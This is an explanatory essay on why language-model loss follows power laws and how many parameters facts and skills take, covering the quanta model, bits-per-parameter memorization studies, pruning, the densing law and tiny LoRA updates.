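If a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its avoidable loss comes from tokens whose prediction depends on a quantum it hasn't learned. The combined frequency of these tokens is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them. Its avoidable loss is then proportional to $(N/C)^{-\alpha}$, which is the power law seen in scaling experiments.

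The growth argument's second premise is that each formulation takes up room, and the last step represents that room with a number, $C$. But the gains from adding parameters shrink quickly. With an exponent of 0.083, doubling a network's parameters doubles its quanta but lowers its avoidable loss by less than 6%, because the new quanta are rarely useful.

Even if this picture is right, developers have some control over what a fixed-size network learns, because the order in which it learns quanta depends on how often each one is useful in the training text. Adding examples of a skill that is rare on the web can move it earlier in that order, although the network may then not learn some other quantum.

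### Evidence for the quanta model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. They gave small networks 500 puzzles. In each, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. They made some puzzles much more common than others, according to a power law. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common. Each network mastered a given puzzle almost completely or not at all, yet the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as the networks grew. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to suit it.

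The evidence from language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. For a few tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta at once. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters would change to predict them better, and many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08 from the measured scaling law. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

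The theory also links the effect of data to the effect of parameters, since a network has to see a rare quantum often enough to learn it. If loss falls with parameters at exponent $\alpha$, it should fall with data at exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Hoffmann's original constants came fairly close, with a predicted data exponent of 0.253 and a fitted one of 0.285. The gap is much wider in the re-fit, where the predicted exponent is 0.258 and the fitted one is 0.366, with a standard error of only 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

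The experiments with limited text are more favourable. Xu and colleagues compared Hoffmann's formula with a law that Michaud had derived from the quanta model, and with their own extension of it, called SoftQ:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens in the training text, and $\rho$ controls how sharply the limit on learning switches from parameters to data. Michaud's law is the case $\rho = 1$. It fitted the measured losses with a root mean square error of 0.013, compared with 0.027 for Hoffmann's formula, even though it has one fewer constant to adjust. SoftQ's error was 0.008. On losses at 400 million tokens, which the team had left out of the fitting, the errors were 0.015 for Michaud's law, 0.031 for Hoffmann's and 0.006 for SoftQ.

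The good fit shows that parameters and data limit learning jointly. It is weaker evidence for separate skills, because Kaplan and colleagues had combined parameters and data in much the same way in 2020 without assuming any. Their formula was

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}} + \frac{B}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

If $E$ is zero and $\rho$ equals $1+\alpha$, SoftQ is a special case of it.

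### How many parameters a quantum takes

The growth argument depends most on the assumption that every quantum takes the same number of parameters, which is the part a scaling law tests least. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) works out what happens if this number changes along the list. If the $k$th quantum takes a number of parameters proportional to $k^{\delta}$, the number of quanta that fit into $N$ parameters grows as $N^{1/(1+\delta)}$, and the scaling exponent becomes $\alpha/(1+\delta)$.

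Each row of this table gives an exponent of 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured. The same scaling curve can therefore come from very different numbers of parameters per skill.

| Cost of later quanta | $\delta$ | Increase in quanta from ten times the parameters | Exponent of quanta frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | −0.5 | 100 times | −1.04 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 10 times | −1.08 |
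| Rises | 1 | 3.2 times | −1.17 |

Each new skill might need fewer parameters if a network can build later skills from parts it already has, as the solver with a stock of 1,000 building blocks does. It might need more if rarer skills are more complicated. The measured group sizes don't show which of these happens, because all three exponents in the last column lie within 0.2 of −1.24. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* states that a scaling curve alone cannot establish the mechanism behind it.

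The number of parameters a network needs to learn a task also depends on its architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss still follows a power law when this number varies at random from task to task. The loss depends on the total number of parameters, $N$, only through $N/c$, where $c$ is the average number needed per task. Tasks that an architecture cannot express directly need a different number of parameters, which changes $c$. An architecture that halved $c$ would lower the loss as much as doubling $N$ would.

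Another difficulty is that quanta include both facts and skills. If most of the rare quanta are facts, the model is consistent with networks needing more parameters to store names and dates but hardly any to learn a new way of reasoning. Testing this requires measuring separately how many parameters facts and skills need.

### Other explanations of the power law

Several theories explain the same curves without assuming a list of separate skills. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, a text or an image consists of many numbers, but real examples may vary in only a few independent ways and so lie close to a surface of low dimension $d$. A network approximates the right answers across this surface piece by piece, and more parameters allow smaller pieces. Halving the width of the pieces takes $2^d$ times as many of them, so the error falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, and falls more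 slowly when $d$ is larger. In this theory, a bigger network gives more precise answers everywhere on the surface, and no skill requires a minimum network size.

*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), a researcher's blog post, hypothesizes that networks learn the patterns in data in order of how much variation they explain. Simple linear networks provably do this. If the strength of the patterns in natural text follows a power law, so will the loss. As in the quanta model, larger networks get further down a list, but here the items are statistical patterns, which a network can learn partially.

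*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a very simple model that predicts the next word from the current word alone. A complete table of predictions for a vocabulary of $d$ words has $d^2$ entries. Enoch and Dohmatob force the table through a narrower layer of width $N$, so that words share parameters, and calculate how much accuracy is lost. They recover the familiar form of scaling law under some conditions, even though nothing in the model corresponds to a separate skill. Their predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of English text.

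Widening the predictor stops helping once its width equals the number of different words in the training data, because it can then reproduce the whole table. Language is far richer than pairs of words, so a real model may be a long way from such a point. The predictor also does not fully explain real scaling laws. In the limit of a very large vocabulary, it gives a power law only if word frequencies fall with an exponent above 1, but Enoch and Dohmatob measured about 0.94 in both collections.

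These theories may partly agree. According to a summary of *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, a dataset can consist either of one dominant surface of low dimension or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The geometric theory would then apply to the first kind of data and the quanta model to the second. The full paper (2024) derives the clusters' power law, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed, from a general model of data. But it also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a larger network may do better on a skill that a smaller one has partly learned, and a network does not have a fixed number of slots that fill one by one.

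### Average loss and the smallest sufficient model

Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has a particular skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss then falls by 0.000005. Making Chinchilla ten times larger would lower the average loss by 0.045, which is 9,000 times as much. A model could gain or lose many such skills without visibly changing the scaling curve, and two models with the same loss could have different skills.

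A scaling law also doesn't give the smallest model that can do a task. Each point on the curve comes from one training run, or from the best of a few. It shows that a network of that size can reach a certain loss, but a smaller one might reach the same loss with better data, a better architecture or better settings. Xu and colleagues, for example, found better settings when they retuned the weight decay. For a mixture of experts, even the $N$ in the formula is ambiguous, since it could mean the parameters stored or those used for each token.

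To prove that a skill requires a network of a certain size, researchers would have to rule out every possible combination of parameter values in a smaller network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, and a training run ends at one of them.

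## How much factual knowledge a parameter can hold

To measure directly what a network has stored, which average loss doesn't show, researchers must know exactly how much information the training text contains. Ordinary text such as an encyclopedia is unsuitable because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge it holds, and a reader can guess many of its facts from the others. Researchers therefore invent facts at random. No network can deduce a random fact, so apart from a few lucky guesses, it must have stored the ones it gets right.

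### Measuring capacity with invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a random name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. The biographies used ordinary English, and in the main experiments the wording and order of the sentences changed each time a person appeared.

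The information in such a dataset is easy to count. Picking one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a passport number holds more information than a gender. For $N$ people with $K$ attributes each, the total is about

$$N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{N} + N K \log_2 D$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names. The first term covers the choice of names and the second covers the attributes. If each of six attributes has 256 possible values, a person's record takes 6 × 8 = 48 bits, plus the name.

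A trained network makes some mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the fewest bits it must have stored to be as accurate as it is, then divide by the number of parameters. A network with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits holds 2.2 bits per parameter.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This figure hardly changed with the network's depth and width, the number of people described, or the kind of attribute. After only 100 exposures, it fell to about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in the training text, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States. After fine-tuning, the networks could also use the stored facts to answer questions about individual people and compare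 their birthdays.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They separated what a model memorizes about its particular training texts from what it learns about the process that produced them. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so everything a model retains about them is memorization, and the most it can retain is its capacity.

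The two figures may differ because a network that learns biographies has to extract facts from varied sentences, while one that memorizes random sequences only has to reproduce them. Some of the first network's parameters may go towards handling the language.

Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on data with patterns memorized individual examples until they were full. The networks then began to generalize, and the amount they had memorized about particular examples fell. A full network can therefore sometimes make room by replacing many separate items with one general rule, but this doesn't work for facts that follow no rule, such as strangers' birthdays.

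Large models are far too small to memorize all their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits. Its loss of 1.97 is equivalent to 2.85 bits per token, so storing its 1.4 trillion training tokens exactly would take about 4 trillion bits, even using the model's own predictions to compress the text. Chinchilla could hold about 6% of that.

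### What changes the number of bits per parameter

Developers often shrink a trained model through quantization, which means rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks with 16-bit numbers and found that rounding to 8 bits lost no knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit network that holds 2 bits per parameter reaches a quarter of the limit set by the counting bound. Switching from 16 bits to 8 lets a developer fit twice as many parameters, and so twice as many facts, into the same memory.

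Architecture mattered less. After 1,000 exposures, all the architectures that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored close to 2 bits per parameter, even without the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and usually contain most of a transformer's parameters. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, and the researchers traced the difference to a particular type of feed-forward layer. An ordinary network also stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture of experts with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, although the mixture used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. The total number of parameters therefore matters much more for storing facts than the number used for each token.

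Useless text had a far larger effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the networks stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures than without the junk. Putting a special token before each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the networks learned on their own that the token marked text worth storing. On the web, the name of a reliable site could serve as this marker. Even without a marker, the loss fell to a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures. A developer whose model seems to have run out of room for facts may therefore be able to recover much of that room by changing the training text.

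### A record for everyone alive

Suppose a model has to hold 47.6 bits about each of 8 billion people, which is almost the size of the six-attribute record above. The total is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 47.6 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits}$$

Storing the records would take about 190 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, 380 billion at 1 bit, or 106 billion at 3.6 bits. These figures leave out the names, and they extrapolate a long way, since the networks that Allen-Zhu and Li trained all had fewer than a billion parameters. A plain file of the records would take up 48 gigabytes, while a network of 190 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 380 gigabytes, about eight times as much.

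Training such a model would be harder than giving it enough parameters to store the records. If each biography is 50 tokens long, showing the model everyone's biography 1,000 times would take 400 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times Chinchilla's training text. Showing each biography 100 times would take only 40 trillion tokens, but the model would have to be twice as large. A model can therefore lack a fact because the fact appeared too rarely in its training text, even when the model has ample capacity to store it.

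In *Scaling laws for fact memorization of large language models*, Lu and colleagues (2024) made a similar estimate for real facts. They trained networks on entries from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in a fixed form, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The number of facts a network could learn grew roughly in proportion to its parameters, and they estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that the networks were trained on each fact only 50 to 200 times, although Lu's analysis suggests that recall keeps improving up to about 1,000 repetitions. If longer training doubled the capacity, as it did for the biographies, 500 billion parameters would be enough.

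Allen-Zhu and Li are much more optimistic, calculating that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The 14 billion bits follow from their experiments, but the comparison is a guess. They estimate that the two sources contain up to 20.5 billion words. At that length, the knowledge would fit only if it averaged less than 0.7 bits per word, and nobody has measured the average. Tests with obscure questions show that real models of this size hold much less knowledge than the estimate suggests.

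### Can a network store facts without growing in proportion?

Basareh and colleagues challenge the idea that parameters must grow in proportion to facts. They generated facts with a subject, a relation and an object. With $n$ entities and three relations, each entity was the subject of three facts, and the object of each fact was a random choice from the same $n$ entities. This gave $N = 3n$ facts. The network received the subject and relation and had to name the object. Basareh and colleagues then looked for the narrowest network with one layer that could learn every fact without error. (A network's width, $d$, is the number of values it uses to represent each token.)

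They trained much more thoroughly than earlier researchers. Each network could see every fact up to 40,000 times, and an automatic search tried many training settings. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width required grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

$$d \approx 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

The narrowest successful network had an average width of 3.3 for 45 facts and 19 for 49,920. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this formula. Outside its embedding table, a network of width $d$ has $12d^2 + 15d$ parameters, which is 4,617 at a width of 19.

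The 4,617 parameters could not have held all the facts. Picking one of 16,640 entities takes about 14 bits, so 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of those parameters, while the counting bound limits a 16-bit parameter to 16 bits. The rest of the information was in the embedding table, which had a row of 19 learned numbers for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations. The table therefore had 16,643 × 19 = 316,217 parameters, about 99% of the total. Dividing 700,000 bits by all 320,834 parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter.

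We would expect the logarithm from the counting bound. Naming one of $n$ objects takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the $N$ facts contain $N \log_2 n$ bits. The number of rows in the table grows in proportion to $N$ and the length of each row grows with $\log N$, so the table's parameter count grows as $N \log N$, the same rate as the information. When the number of facts doubled from 24,960 to 49,920, the total number of parameters rose by a factor of about 2.2.

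Basareh and colleagues report this total themselves. It is between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all the datasets with at least 1,560 facts, and there are signs that it levels off. They also suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, but their total doesn't support that.

Two of their other experiments changed where the facts had to be stored. In one, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced a large set of entities and a single relation with 96 entities and 96 relations. The embedding table shrank, and the network had to be over seven times as wide. In the other, they fixed the width at 8 and added layers. The totals calculated from their published measurements are similar throughout.

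| Network | Facts | Parameters in the embedding table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 19, 16,640 entities | 49,920 | 316,217 | 4,617 | 2.2 |
| 1 layer, width 6, 9,216 entities | 9,216 | 55,302 | 522 | 2.2 |
| 1 layer, width 45, 96 entities | 9,216 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 1.8 |
| 16 layers, width 8, about 1,600 entities | 4,850 | about 13,000 | 13,968 | 1.9 |

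The number of bits per parameter stayed close to two, even though the embedding table held nearly all of one network's parameters and only a quarter of another's. A commercial language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells out new names from existing tokens, so its embedding table doesn't gain a row when a new person becomes famous. The extra information has to go into the existing parameters. Basareh and colleagues say they have not tested whether the logarithmic rule holds with a table of fixed size, but the counting bound means it can't hold indefinitely.

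In these experiments, measured capacity depended heavily on training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per update, the required width grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$, much faster than a logarithm. A badly trained network can therefore seem full when it isn't. Training also affected whether the networks benefited from datasets in which some facts followed from others (if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's). With the full search for settings, the networks needed less width for these datasets than for random facts, but this advantage disappeared with the limited search.

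### Fewer parameters with more precision

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that seems to contradict the experiments. Kajitsuka and Sato (2025), in *On the optimal memorization capacity of transformers*, showed that a transformer can memorize $N$ sequences with one label each using about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. They also showed that it needs at least about that many to be able to memorize every possible set of yes-or-no labels. A million labels would then need only about 1,000 parameters.

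But a million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each of the 1,000 parameters would have to hold about 1,000 bits. The proof uses fewer parameters by making each one more precise. Leaving out logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{N}$ parameters of 16 bits each can hold $N$ bits only if $N$ is at most 256. For larger $N$, a network with 16-bit parameters needs more than $\sqrt{N}$ of them, and its memory must grow at least in proportion to the number of labels.

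### Obscure questions for real models

Researchers can measure exactly how much a model stores when it learns random facts, but real models learn from messy text, and nobody knows how many bits of fact that text contains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) compared real models by asking them 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened, or a computer scientist's research field and one of their works.

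Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to a leading commercial model. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier. The revised study leaves out 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers.

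Li then tested 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$). Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token ($R^2 = 0.67$ against $0.41$). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that experts hold facts even while they are inactive.

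Some of the close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. The first five reference models have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, and each tier contains questions that one model could answer and the next smaller one could not. Li also removed about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Scores on such a test are bound to rise fairly steadily with size. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that Li did not design, also tracked size closely ($R^2$ = 0.904), although only ten of the models had published scores.

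*NanoKnow* (2026) also supports the link between model size and factual knowledge. It uses nanochat, a family of small models with public training text, so researchers can check whether the answer to a question appeared in that text. The larger models answered more questions from memory. Supplying the relevant passage helped every model and helped the smallest most.

### Have newer models become better at storing facts?

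Li also examined whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The interval includes zero, so there is no clear evidence of improvement.

On tests that depend more on reasoning, newer models did much better than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month. According to the "densing law", a trend observed in such tests, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed this trend, Li's scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month, far above the top of the measured interval.

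The data rule out anything close to the densing law, but a gradual increase in the number of facts that models hold per parameter is still possible. A gain of 0.33 points a month is about four points a year, which at Li's fitted rate is equivalent to making a model 1.8 times larger. The densing law implies a factor of nearly 11 a year.

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers who publish as Sturb and LawrenceC independently reran an earlier version of this analysis. They allowed for differences between companies and between model families, removed the open reference models and changed the scoring, and still found almost no improvement over time.

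### Weaknesses of the test

Other parts of the study were less robust. Sturb and LawrenceC judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, often because two people or places shared a name. They also found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated sizes of the leading closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li, the sole author, replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. The revised version uses simpler scoring and gives ranges for its estimates. A score still predicts a model's size only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

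Li's scoring also counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. The newer model scored 51.1% overall and the older one 72.6%, but that doesn't show that the newer model had stored less. As developers train models to be more cautious about uncertain answers, this kind of test will increasingly understate how much they have stored. It could also hide improvement over time if newer open models refuse more often.

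A model may lack a fact because of its training text rather than its size, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the network is full. Li found that models recognized computer scientists with fewer than 50 citations at most 15% of the time, while the average for those with over 10,000 was 59%. Even for the entities with the widest coverage on Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. The experiments on exposure would predict this gap, since texts often name a famous bridge but seldom mention when it opened.

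### How far the growth argument holds for facts

Networks can also lose facts when developers add too many new ones. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* describes experiments that added specialist knowledge during training. Each model retained knowledge much less well beyond a certain threshold, which was higher for larger models. A network that ran out of room would behave this way, but training on a lot of one kind of text might also cause forgetting in a network with room to spare, so the threshold does not directly measure capacity.

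The growth argument is largely right for unrelated facts. A full network can store more of them only if it gets larger, loses something it has stored or stores what it has more efficiently. In the best measurements, storing one bit takes around half a parameter, and the one apparent exception disappears once the embedding table is counted. Storage can become only so much more efficient. A network of 16-bit parameters that holds 2 bits in each could never hold more than eight times as much.

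Each fact takes up few parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a 48-bit record takes 24. If 130 million people are born each year, a model that adds a record for each of them needs about 3 billion more parameters a year, or 1.6% of the 190 billion it needs for everyone alive. It needs fewer if it can discard unused records, and no extra parameters if the system looks the records up in a database instead.

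The measurements also apply only to facts that a network cannot derive. There are a million products of two whole numbers between 0 and 999, and writing each one down takes about 20 bits. A network that memorized them all would need about 10 million parameters, at 2 bits per parameter, while one that had learned to multiply would need to store only the procedure.

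## How many parameters a new skill takes

Learning to multiply, instead of memorizing products, saves more parameters as the numbers get longer. A table for all whole numbers below a million would contain $10^{12}$ products of up to 40 bits each, which would take 20 trillion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Long multiplication works for all of these numbers and for longer ones too. It uses the 100 products of two single digits, a similar table for addition, and rules for carrying and for lining up the columns. The 100 products take 7 bits each, or 700 bits in all. Even if the rest takes several times as much, the whole procedure fits into about 4,000 bits, or 2,000 parameters.

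The procedure takes up less space than a table of answers but needs more steps. Multiplying two six-digit numbers with it requires 36 single-digit products and a series of additions, while the table requires one look-up.

Training may also fail to find the procedure. A network can memorize some products, learn a few rough rules (an even number times anything is even) and still get most long multiplications wrong. The figure of 2,000 parameters is for a procedure that somebody wrote down. A trained network could use a very different number for a skill, and researchers have tried to measure that number in several ways.

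### Shrinking a trained model

If skills take less room than facts, they should survive longer as researchers shrink a model. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* by pruning, or setting some of a trained model's parameters to zero. They chose the parameters so that each layer's output changed as little as possible.

The researchers tested recall with questions the models had to answer from memory. To test skills separately, they put everything the model needed into the prompt. In some tasks, the prompt contained a passage with the answer, or with a made-up answer that contradicted what the model had learned. In others, it contained 32 examples of an invented rule, each with four whole numbers and a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the rule from its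 input while its parameters stay the same.

The table shows how many parameters Jin and colleagues could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. The figures are averages over four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters.

| Task | Parameters removed |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answer web questions from memory | 40% |
| Find a trivia answer in a supplied passage | 50% |
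| Find the answer to a search query in a supplied passage | 60% |
| Use a made-up answer from a supplied passage | 70% |
| Learn a linear rule from examples | 60% |
| Learn a small neural network's rule from examples | 60% |
| Learn a decision tree from examples | 70% |

Jin and colleagues also compared models that Meta had trained separately at different sizes on the same amount of text, because pruning itself might be especially damaging to facts. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered recall by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters scored within 5% of the largest one on questions that came with a passage.

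Jin and colleagues conjecture that storage for independent facts has to grow in proportion to their number, while one general learning mechanism can serve many different rules. Their results fit this conjecture but don't show how small the mechanism is, because a 13-billion-parameter model that has lost 60% of its parameters still has over 5 billion. The skill they tested, labelling sets of four numbers, is also simple compared with proving a theorem.

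### Training on knowledge and code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found a similar difference in models trained from scratch. For each of nine computing budgets, they trained models ranging from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, with less text for the larger ones, and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss on each of 19 sets of test questions. Some sets tested factual knowledge and others tested code writing, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning.

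The best model size was larger for knowledge than for average text, and smaller for code. In other words, extra parameters helped more with knowledge, and extra training text helped more with code. Roberts and colleagues noticed this pattern on half of the tests and then confirmed it on the other half.

The training text contained about 58% factual documents and 20% code, which could have produced the difference by itself. To check, Roberts and colleagues trained more models on the smallest budget, varying the share of code from 11% to over 80% and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. When they compared equal shares, knowledge still required the larger model. They suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

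The same experiment gives the growth argument some support. The best model size for code increased with the share of code, so learning more about programming did take more parameters. Some of those parameters may store facts, since programmers have to remember the names of many commands, but the tests don't separate factual recall from reasoning. The experiment also measures the best way to divide a budget, not the smallest network that can do the job.

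### The Densing Law

A different approach is to track how large a model has to be to reach a given score as developers' methods improve. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) does this with a measure called capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in a given model, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number a model from a fixed reference series would need to match the given model's test results. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

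The law describes the highest density that any model had reached by date $t$:

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

The density therefore doubles every $\ln 2 / A$. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that the Tsinghua University team behind the law fitted $A$ and $B$ to 29 open models and found a doubling time of about 3.3 months. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the figure in Li's study of obscure facts, a score that requires 70 billion parameters today would require 6.5 billion in a year and 600 million in two. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because after ten and a half years the same score would require only one parameter.

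A model's density depends on the reference series and the tests used to measure it. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, and it relies on widely used benchmarks. Developers know them and can train on similar questions, which raises a small model's score without making the model equally good at other work.

Density also rises when developers train a model for longer. The 35-billion-parameter model that matches Chinchilla through longer training has a density of 2 relative to a reference series trained on 20 tokens per parameter, even though its designers may have found no better way to represent a skill. The trend in density therefore reflects both better methods and fuller use of each network. It still counts against the growth argument, because either change lets a network of the same size do more.

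Li found no such trend for facts and concludes that developers have learned to use parameters more efficiently only for procedures and language. This agrees with the pruning results. But developers try much harder to raise scores on reasoning tests than on questions about little-known museums, so their training priorities may explain some of the difference.

### Very small updates

Fine-tuning allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can choose how many parameters to train. Studies from 2018 and 2020 restricted training to a limited number of directions and looked for the smallest number that still gave good results, called the intrinsic dimension. It was often far smaller than the number of parameters in the network.

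A common method today is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. Most of a network's parameters are in large grids of numbers, or matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The number of columns in $B$ is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million parameters, while an adapter of rank 1 adds only 8,192.

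In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. When the models learned from written examples, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but later fell behind, and lower-rank ones did so sooner. The researchers concluded that these adapters had run out of capacity.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. In this kind of training, the model tries to solve a problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and the algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. On two sets of math problems, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning.

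Thinking Machines had expected this, because reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per attempt. The algorithm works out how to change the parameters from the text of the attempt, then multiplies the change by a number that depends on the mark. The model wrote the text itself, so only the mark tells it anything new about which answers are right. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, one right-or-wrong mark carries on average

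$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. If the model never succeeds, each mark carries no information and the model learns nothing.

Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At a limit of about 1 bit per attempt, the marks carried at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit. A worked solution carries roughly 1 bit per token and may be thousands of tokens long, but many of those bits concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The limit per attempt applies to this family of algorithms with this kind of mark, and more detailed feedback could carry more.

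### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the updates much smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions in which each matrix of the original model has its strongest effect and changes the matrix only along those directions, in a few fixed random patterns. Training sets the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same strengths, so the whole update may be just a few numbers.

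They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, then averaged its scores over six tests.

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Averaged over six tests, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87% of it. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. But they also report a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, so the true improvement on GSM8K may be only a few points, and the six-test average is better evidence.

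Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, as much as the sentence "Check each step carefully." That isn't enough room for the rules of algebra. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by getting it to write longer solutions.

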